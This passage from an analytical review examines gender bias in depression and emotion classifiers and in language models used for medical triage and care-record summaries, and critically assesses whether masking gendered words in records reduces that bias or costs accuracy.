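| Junias and colleagues, Mental-RoBERTa | True positive rate | 0.53 | 0.39 |
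| Junias and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | True positive rate | 0.81 | 0.74 |

The results don't consistently favour either gender. Sherman and colleagues' results are the most informative about masking. Each of their classifiers was trained on only one gender, so it could not use gender to predict depression, and masking would have had no association between the two to remove. Yet even the classifier trained on women did better on men. The test sets had only about 300 men and 265 women, so differences of 5 to 7 points could be due to chance. Some people write in the depression forum on behalf of a friend or relative, which makes the labels unreliable.

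The results for people of colour come from small groups, and they reverse in the smaller Twitter dataset, where F1 was 0.41 for women of colour and 0.76 for men of colour. Gierschmann's test sentences came from only eight people, and the training data probably included some of the same sentences.

Gierschmann also reports large gender differences in false positive rates, but these figures are unreliable. To avoid dividing by zero, the calculation adds one false positive to each gender's count. Because the groups differ in size, this creates a difference even where the classifier made no mistakes. For example, the model identified "feelings of worthlessness" perfectly, but its ratio of false positive rates was 0.65, well outside the thesis's fairness range of 0.8 to 1.2.

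### Emotions that classifiers miss in men's posts

*Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study, and it covers emotions instead of depression. It analysed 1.7 million posts by 146,883 users of TalkLife, a platform where people share how they feel. The users had tagged their own posts with a mood such as "lonely" or "furious" and stated their gender. The researchers ran three kinds of classifier on the posts: dictionary methods that look up words in fixed lists, fine-tuned models similar to BERT, and nine language models with 8 to 30 billion parameters.

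The researchers counted two kinds of error. In a valence error, the classifier mistakes a negative mood for a positive one or the reverse. In a salience error, it labels an emotional post as neutral. For the dictionary methods and fine-tuned models, they compared valence errors separately for positive and negative posts. Men's posts had significantly more errors in all 18 comparisons. They also had significantly more errors in 115 of 144 comparisons of single moods. Women's posts did not have significantly more errors in any of the 144. The language models also made more errors on men's posts.

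Suppose a classifier misses 40% of women's sad posts and 45% of men's. Even if women and men are equally sad, it will detect 9% more sadness among women (0.60 / 0.55 = 1.09). This kind of distortion was above 10% in 48% of the combinations of model and mood that Smirnov and colleagues examined. Averaged over all models, it was 16% for "lonely", 9% for "sad" and 4% for "annoyed".

Explicit gender words can't explain this gap. The classifiers had no information about who wrote each post, and a dictionary method doesn't try to infer this. It makes more mistakes about men because their wording matches its word lists less often. If a lonely man writes "my wife's away again, whatever", changing "wife" to "spouse" doesn't help the classifier detect his loneliness.

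Men may also choose mood tags that fit their posts less well, which would look like classifier error. A smaller dataset makes this unlikely to be the whole explanation. It contains 1,001 descriptions of events, each with an emotion assigned in advance, and human annotators guessed the emotion after the researchers removed the word for it. They were wrong about 27.8% of the time for men's descriptions and 23.6% for women's. A classifier trained on such annotators' labels would inherit this bias.

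The TalkLife results may be compatible with those of Sherman and colleagues, even though the latter's classifiers did better on men. The TalkLife study counts only emotions that a classifier missed or reversed, while an overall score can also reflect false alarms. Sherman and colleagues observed that their classifiers seemed to flag too many women as depressed. If classifiers detect distress more readily in women's writing, they could both miss more distressed men and wrongly flag more women.

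### Remedies other than masking

None of these studies tried masking, but three tested other remedies. Aguirre and colleagues balanced the training data so that all four groups were the same size. F1 for men of colour rose only from 0.45 to 0.48, while it fell by 15 points for White women and White men and by 9 points for women of colour. The groups became more equal mainly because the classifier got worse for most of them, and it got worse partly because balancing left less training data.

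Gierschmann added training sentences for whichever gender had fewer examples of a symptom category. The extra sentences were copies of existing ones, versions with synonyms, or versions translated into another language and back. In the model that predicted symptom categories, the F1 gap between men and women shrank from 10 points to 6 or 7. Women's scores barely changed, so the gap shrank almost entirely because men's scores fell.

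Junias and colleagues retrained Mental-RoBERTa with a "worst-group loss", which makes training concentrate on whichever group the model currently predicts worst. For GPT-4o-mini, they wrote a prompt that listed linguistic signs of depression and told the model to treat people equally regardless of gender. They judged fairness by true positive rates alone, but their published figures also reveal the false positive rates. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of depressed and healthy people whom a model classifies correctly, so:

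false positive rate = 1 + true positive rate − 2 × balanced accuracy

| Model | Depressed women found | Depressed men found | Healthy women flagged | Healthy men flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental-RoBERTa | 53% | 39% | 8% | 5% |
| Mental-RoBERTa, worst-group loss | 82% | 73% | 35% | 32% |
| GPT-4o-mini, ordinary prompt | 81% | 74% | 23% | 36% |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompt on fairness | 81% | 78% | 27% | 38% |

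The worst-group loss helped Mental-RoBERTa find many more depressed people and narrowed the gap between women and men, but the model then flagged about a third of healthy people as depressed. The fairness prompt reduced GPT-4o-mini's gap in true positive rates from 7 points to 3, but left a gap of about 11 points in false alarm rates, which the researchers' fairness measure doesn't capture. All these gaps are uncertain because there were only 42 depressed participants.

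### Experiments that removed gender from patients' posts

No published experiment appears to have masked gendered words in patients' own writing and then compared how many depressed women and men a classifier missed. Sheng and colleagues studied dementia transcripts, but they removed model weights rather than words. The closest tests of masking examined medical advice from language models.

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, removed gender markers from 147 Reddit posts with medical questions and 61 cases that paired a cancer patient's message with a summary of the medical record. They left out conditions specific to one sex. Four language models decided whether each patient could manage the problem at home. Removing gender markers changed 7.4% of these recommendations, but adding typing errors changed 7.0% and adding extra spaces changed 6.4%. Much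 of the effect may therefore come from changing the text in any way, rather than from removing gender specifically.

A larger test points the same way. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, had GPT-4o rewrite Reddit posts and other medical cases without gender, so "28F" became "28". They compared the answers of five language models with the majority judgement of three doctors who had read the original version. On whether the patient needed to see a clinician, accuracy changed as follows:

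| Reader | Original | Gender removed | Gender swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual doctors | 94% | 92% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 88% | 90% |
| Llama 3.3 | 90% | 89% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93% | 77% | 79% |

Removing gender and swapping it lowered accuracy by similar amounts, so the missing information is unlikely to be the main cause of the drop. The figures combine Reddit posts with exam-style cases, so they are only a rough guide to patients' own writing. They still suggest that a hospital should test a language model on masked posts before relying on it, even if the masking looks harmless to a doctor.

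### The case for masking self-descriptions

Supporters of masking can reply that people do state their gender in their own writing. Gierschmann identified the gender of all 20 people behind the symptom sentences by searching their Reddit histories for gendered terms such as "woman" and "guy". A simple rule can change "28F" to "28" or "I'm a girl" to "I'm a person" without changing the description of symptoms.

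As with patient notes, masking gendered words is worth doing when the link between gender and label comes from how the data were collected, for example if the depressed posts come from a forum for new mothers and the others from a gaming forum. The classifier could still learn to use "baby" and the names of games, so the developer would also need better data.

Masking self-descriptions does little harm unless the author's sex is medical evidence, as it can be with abdominal pain. It would harm a depression classifier less, but the developer should record each author's gender separately before deleting it from the text. Without that record, the developer cannot check whether the classifier misses more women or more men. Sherman and colleagues and Gierschmann could compare women with men only because each text's author had stated their gender somewhere.

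## Large language models given records without gender

A hospital that uses a large language model can mask only the notes it sends. The model has already learned which illnesses, jobs and ways of speaking go with which gender, and the hospital can't change that. If a note doesn't state the patient's gender, the model may ignore gender, infer it, or use a default.

Complete masking still makes the model treat otherwise identical notes about a woman and a man alike, apart from random variation in its answers. But the answer could be better or worse than those the patients would have got from unmasked notes.

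### One set of symptoms, seven patients

Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, gave three models the same complaint: two weeks of constant headache, blurred vision, nausea most mornings and seeing spots. Only the last sentence varied, describing the patient as a man or a woman aged 25, 38 or 65, or as a 38-year-old whose gender was not stated. Each model answered each of the seven versions 30 times, for a total of 630 trials. In each trial, the model had to name a diagnosis, rate the severity and choose between the emergency room, a doctor's appointment and self-care.

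| Sent to the emergency room | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 25 | 0% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Man, 25 | 23.3% | 96.7% | 66.7% |
| Woman, 38 | 0% | 100% | 73.3% |
| Man, 38 | 33.3% | 100% | 93.3% |
| No gender, 38 | 16.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Woman, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Man, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |

For 25-year-old patients, all three models recommended the emergency room far less often for women than for men, but there was no difference at age 65. Wong's abstract gives p < 0.001 for all three gaps at age 25, but the detailed results give 0.011 for Gemini.

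The version without gender tests masking. Claude sent every 38-year-old to the emergency room, so there was no gap for masking to close. Without a gender in the record, Gemini did so in 5 of 30 trials, halfway between 0 of 30 for women and 10 of 30 for men, though with numbers this small the differences could be chance. GPT did so in all 30 trials, compared with 22 for women and 28 for men. In the naive Bayes example, the masked score had to lie between the woman's and the man's because it was an average of the two. A prompted model's result doesn't have to fall between them, and GPT treated the patient without a gender at least as urgently as men.

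Wong didn't test a 25-year-old with gender left out. The gaps between women and men were largest at that age, so it would be most useful to know there whether masking brings women up to the men's level or men down to the women's.

Wong also didn't compare the models' answers with clinicians' answers, so the experiment can't show whether masking made them more accurate. But Wong argues that the symptoms suggest raised pressure inside the skull, which needs urgent investigation whatever the cause. If so, masking improved GPT's advice for 38-year-old women, while with Gemini it would have helped some women and harmed some men.

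### A diagnosis that lowers the urgency

Wong attributes the gap to "diagnostic substitution", in which the models use gender and age to choose a diagnosis and then use the diagnosis to choose the urgency. One possible cause of the symptoms is idiopathic intracranial hypertension, which is raised pressure around the brain with no known cause. It is five to nine times as common in women as in men and mainly affects women of childbearing age. Doctors usually manage it through outpatient appointments, although it can cause permanent loss of sight. Another possible cause is a tumour or other mass, which requires an emergency scan.

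Gemini's answers partly fit this account. It diagnosed idiopathic intracranial hypertension in every trial with a woman of 25 or 38, but in 77% of trials with a man of 25 and 27% with a man of 38. It never gave that diagnosis to patients of 65, the age at which the gap in urgency also disappeared. Without a stated gender, it gave the diagnosis in 93% of trials, so it treated the masked patient much like a woman.

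Other results fit this explanation less well. Gemini also mentioned a mass, lesion or tumour in 87% of its answers about the younger women, so most of those answers still included the more dangerous possibility. Claude named idiopathic intracranial hypertension for every 25-year-old man and woman, yet it sent nearly all the men and hardly any of the women to the emergency room. Wong points out that it also listed a mass for 97% of those men. But among the 38-year-olds, Claude gave 87% of the women the supposedly less urgent diagnosis and still sent all the women to the emergency room. A direct test would give the model the diagnosis and vary only the gender.

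A real difference in base rates can be good evidence about the diagnosis. Wong objects to using it to recommend less urgent care when both likely causes are urgent. The practical difference in the advice may be smaller than it appears in the table, because many of the answers that recommended a doctor's appointment for women also called for urgent evaluation.

The percentages show how consistently a model responds to one text across thirty answers, not rates among patients. A different headache, or the same one described in different words, might produce another pattern. Wong chose cheaper, faster models because companies are most likely to build symptom checkers on them.

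### Emergency cases without name, age or gender

The emergency triage study by Young and Matthews tested masking on far more cases, using 9,346 pairs that differed only in the patient's gender and first name. To mask the records, the researchers removed the name, age and gender and changed any remaining pronouns to "they". The table shows how often each model gave the two versions in a pair different urgency levels. It also shows weighted kappa, which measures how well the model's levels agreed with the hospital's. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and large disagreements lower it more than small ones.

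| Model | Different levels, gender stated | Different levels, masked | Agreement: gender stated → masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 0.60 → 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 0.46 → 0.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 0.54 → 0.45 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.50 → 0.46 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.44 → 0.21 |

DeepSeek's 11.9% may have nothing to do with gender. The two masked versions of a case should be identical, so a model that rates them differently is giving different answers to the same text. This can happen even at the setting Young and Matthews used, which is meant to produce the same answer every time. Such inconsistency is a simpler explanation than their conclusion that masking works for some models and not for others.

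The direction of the disagreements supports this reading. With gender stated, DeepSeek's disagreements went against women by 2.15 to 1. For chest pain, it rated the female version as less urgent in 91 pairs and the male version in 10. After masking, the overall ratio was 1.00. So masking removed DeepSeek's bias against women, although the mismatch ratio hardly changed. Anyone who runs a swap test on a prompted model should also send it the same text twice, to measure how much of the mismatch is random. Young and Matthews did this only for Gemini.

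Agreement with the hospital's levels fell in all five models, but some or all of the loss may come from removing age, which matters in triage. Young and Matthews therefore removed only the name and gender with two of the models. DeepSeek changed 12.9% of its original levels, barely more than it changed on apparently identical texts. Gemini changed 18.0%, but it also changed 18.5% when the researchers replaced a first name with another of the same gender and race. They had also run these versions on a different service from the originals. Much of Gemini's 18% may therefore also be unrelated to gender.

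In the version that kept age, DeepSeek's disagreements still disfavored women by 1.25 to 1. Young and Matthews attribute this to age, possibly combined with the symptoms. That explanation is doubtful, because the woman and man in each pair are the same age. Young and Matthews were also comparing the masked cases with the originals, which still included gender.

Asking a model to be fair was less reliable than masking. Young and Matthews told the models to judge only clinical severity and ignore demographics. Gemini's ratio fell from 1.34 to 1.10 with no loss of agreement, but DeepSeek's stayed above 2. The share of pairs with different levels rose to 34% in Mistral and 38% in GPT-4.1-Nano. The researchers say the instruction may have drawn attention to gender, though it may also have made the models more erratic in general.

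### The cost in accuracy

Masking lowered the accuracy of trained occupation classifiers by about one percentage point. Some prompted models have lost much more. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina and colleagues also asked whether patients could manage at home and whether they needed a test or referral, in addition to whether they should see a clinician. These are the accuracies on those two questions before and after GPT-4o rewrote the cases without gender:

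| Reader | Manage at home | Test or referral |
|---|---|---|
| Individual doctors | 85.4% → 83.5% | 92.1% → 89.9% |
| GPT-4o | 85.2% → 86.7% | 93.4% → 88.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 90.7% → 88.2% | 89.3% → 87.4% |
| Qwen2.5 | 84.4% → 79.6% | 92.5% → 79.5% |
| MedGemma | 77.8% → 73.1% | 74.4% → 70.1% |

Llama lost about as much accuracy as the doctors did, while Qwen lost far more on tests and referrals. A fifth model, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, did worst on whether the patient needed to see a clinician. Its accuracy fell from 83% to 60% and its balanced accuracy from 0.81 to 0.51, where guessing would give 0.50.

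Masking a case might change the correct answer, so a changed recommendation isn't necessarily a mistake. To check this, the researchers kept only the cases where most doctors gave the same answer before and after the rewriting. Averaged over two changes to gender and two to the patient's tone, the doctors' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, while GPT-4o and Llama lost about 3.5 points, Qwen 13 and DeepSeek 14. Most of the changed recommendations therefore seem to be mistakes. The neutral wording may itself have shifted the answers, as it did in the study of feedback on medical students.

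*The Medium is the Message*, a 2025 study by Gourabathina and colleagues, compared accuracy for women and men. Besides patients' messages, it used 1,333 exam-style cases, which four models had to diagnose from either the written case or a simulated conversation with the patient. Removing gender lowered accuracy by 8.5 points on written cases and by 7.3 to 7.6 points in the conversational versions, but it also narrowed the gap in accuracy between male and female patients. Adding stray spaces reduced accuracy about as much as removing gender did (8.7 points on written cases), and the two changes had also had similar effects on the recommendations for patients' messages.

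The errors on the patients' messages were often dangerous. After the researchers removed gender, the rate at which models wrongly told people to look after themselves was 3.3 percentage points higher than when the original messages were rerun. In the 2026 study, by contrast, most of the models tended to recommend unnecessary care. The two studies used mostly different models, so a hospital can't assume that its model will err toward unnecessary care on masked notes.

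### Guessing the patient's gender

For messages without gender, the researchers in the 2025 study asked each model to guess the patient's gender, and found that recommendations differed between the patients it took for women and those it took for men. According to MIT News, the study found about 7% more errors for female patients, "even when the researchers removed all gender cues", but the paper gives the 7% as an example from messages with added spaces, which still stated the patient's gender.

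The guesses themselves were little better than chance, with 55% correct for the best model. This limits the harm to actual women. Suppose a model guesses correctly for 55% of women and 55% of men, and treats the patients it takes for women 10 points worse. It takes 55% of women and 45% of men for women, so the difference between actual women and men is:

(0.55 − 0.45) × 10 = 1 point

Cause and effect could also be reversed, with the model guessing "man" because a case looks serious. In the cancer messages, GPT-4 didn't recommend urgent action for any patient it guessed was a woman, which is consistent with both explanations.

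A patient's social circumstances can also lead a model to guess a gender. Ngo, Bazoge and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health*, used the social histories from 958 patient notes at a French university hospital. French marks gender in many nouns and adjectives, so they turned each history into a list of facts such as "married: yes", and gave every occupation in both its masculine and feminine forms. Nine models then rated each patient's gender on a scale from 1 (female) to 7 (male), with 4 meaning uncertain.

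The researchers measured how far the ratings x strayed from 4 on average, with a plus sign if they leaned male and a minus sign if they leaned female:

score = ± √(average of (x − 4)²)

A model that always answered "uncertain" would score 0, and the maximum is 3. On a subset of 100 notes, masking lowered the score for every model tested, but by very different amounts:

| Model | Full text | Neutralised facts |
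|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 2.51 | 2.25 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 2.48 | 1.56 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 2.34 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 1.88 | 0.96 |

The smaller Llama was almost as confident about gender without the gendered words as with them. Occupation was the main clue. Most models associated manual workers with men, and office and service employees with women. Several also associated smoking or drinking with men. Five of nine human volunteers relied on similar stereotypes, while the other four mostly stayed neutral.

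The score measures how confident a model is, not whether it is right. If most of the manual workers in the notes were men, guessing "male" would be a reasonable inference. Ngo and colleagues also asked the models only about gender, not treatment, so their results can't show whether masking made care more equal or more accurate. When they told the models to ignore gendered language, Qwen answered "uncertain" every time and Llama mostly refused to answer. Ngo and colleagues consider such prompts a promising remedy, but a model that declines to state a gender may still use the same associations when it suggests a diagnosis.

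*Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) provides direct evidence that a model's internal representation of gender can affect its medical predictions. The researchers located this representation in three open-weight models, mainly in the layers that process each word's representation separately. They then used patching, which replaces some of the numbers a model computes for one text with those it computed for another. Patching the gender representation changed the patients that the models invented for a given illness and the models' predictions of a patient's risk of depression. The researchers did not test whether the new predictions were fairer or more accurate. Their work suggests a way to check masking, by testing whether a note that mentions a husband but no pronouns still triggers the representation for "woman".

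A model's associations between disease and gender can also be stronger than the real ones. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias* cites earlier work in which GPT-4 invented patients with rheumatoid arthritis, 97% of them women, although the true share is about 66%. If a masked note mentions this disease, such a model may overestimate the probability that the patient is a woman.

### Summaries of care records

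Prompted models also summarise records for people who then decide what care to provide. Rickman tested such summaries using London social workers' assessments of older people's needs. Llama 3 produced a gender-swapped version of each text. Four models then summarised both versions at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries.

Gemma, the model whose summaries understated women's needs, used about 5% more words for physical health problems and 8% more for mental health problems when summarising the male versions. It used "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women, often to describe a medical history. Its summary of one man's record included "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while its summary of the female version included only "subsequent health complications". Rickman checked the extra illnesses in men's summaries and found that Gemma had left them out of women's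 summaries rather than inventing them for men.

Summaries from the two older models, BART and T5, differed less by gender, mostly in which facts they included. BART, for example, included one woman's "unwise decisions" about her care in her summary but left them out of the male version. Llama 3, which treated women and men alike, may have had a small advantage because it had also corrected and rewritten all the texts that the models summarised.

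Gemma's summaries for men described more health problems than those for women, which could get men more help. This also led software that rates the tone of a text to score the men's summaries as more negative, which a simple audit could have mistaken for bias against men. Rickman also had to discard one rating program because it gave different scores to the male and female versions of the original records.

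Rickman did not test records without gender. Masking would give the male and female versions of a record the same summary, but Gemma might then write the vaguer kind of summary for everyone. A council would need to check how many of the diagnoses in the original record appear in the summary of the masked one.

### Cases left out of the tests

Rickman excluded records that mentioned domestic violence or sex-specific body parts, for example through a history of mastectomy, because changing the gender would make the situation no longer comparable. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina and colleagues excluded any case that contained a word from a long list. The list includes "pregnant" and "prostate", but also "thyroid", "hormone", "ultrasound" and "period", so the phrase "two-week period" could be enough to exclude a case.

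These exclusions make sense in a test of whether models react to gender when it shouldn't matter. They also mean the measured losses in accuracy come from cases where gender was supposed to be irrelevant. A hospital or council that masks all its records would also mask the excluded cases, where the loss could be greater. For example, masking a domestic violence record could leave a social worker unable to tell which refuges would accept the person, since many take only women.
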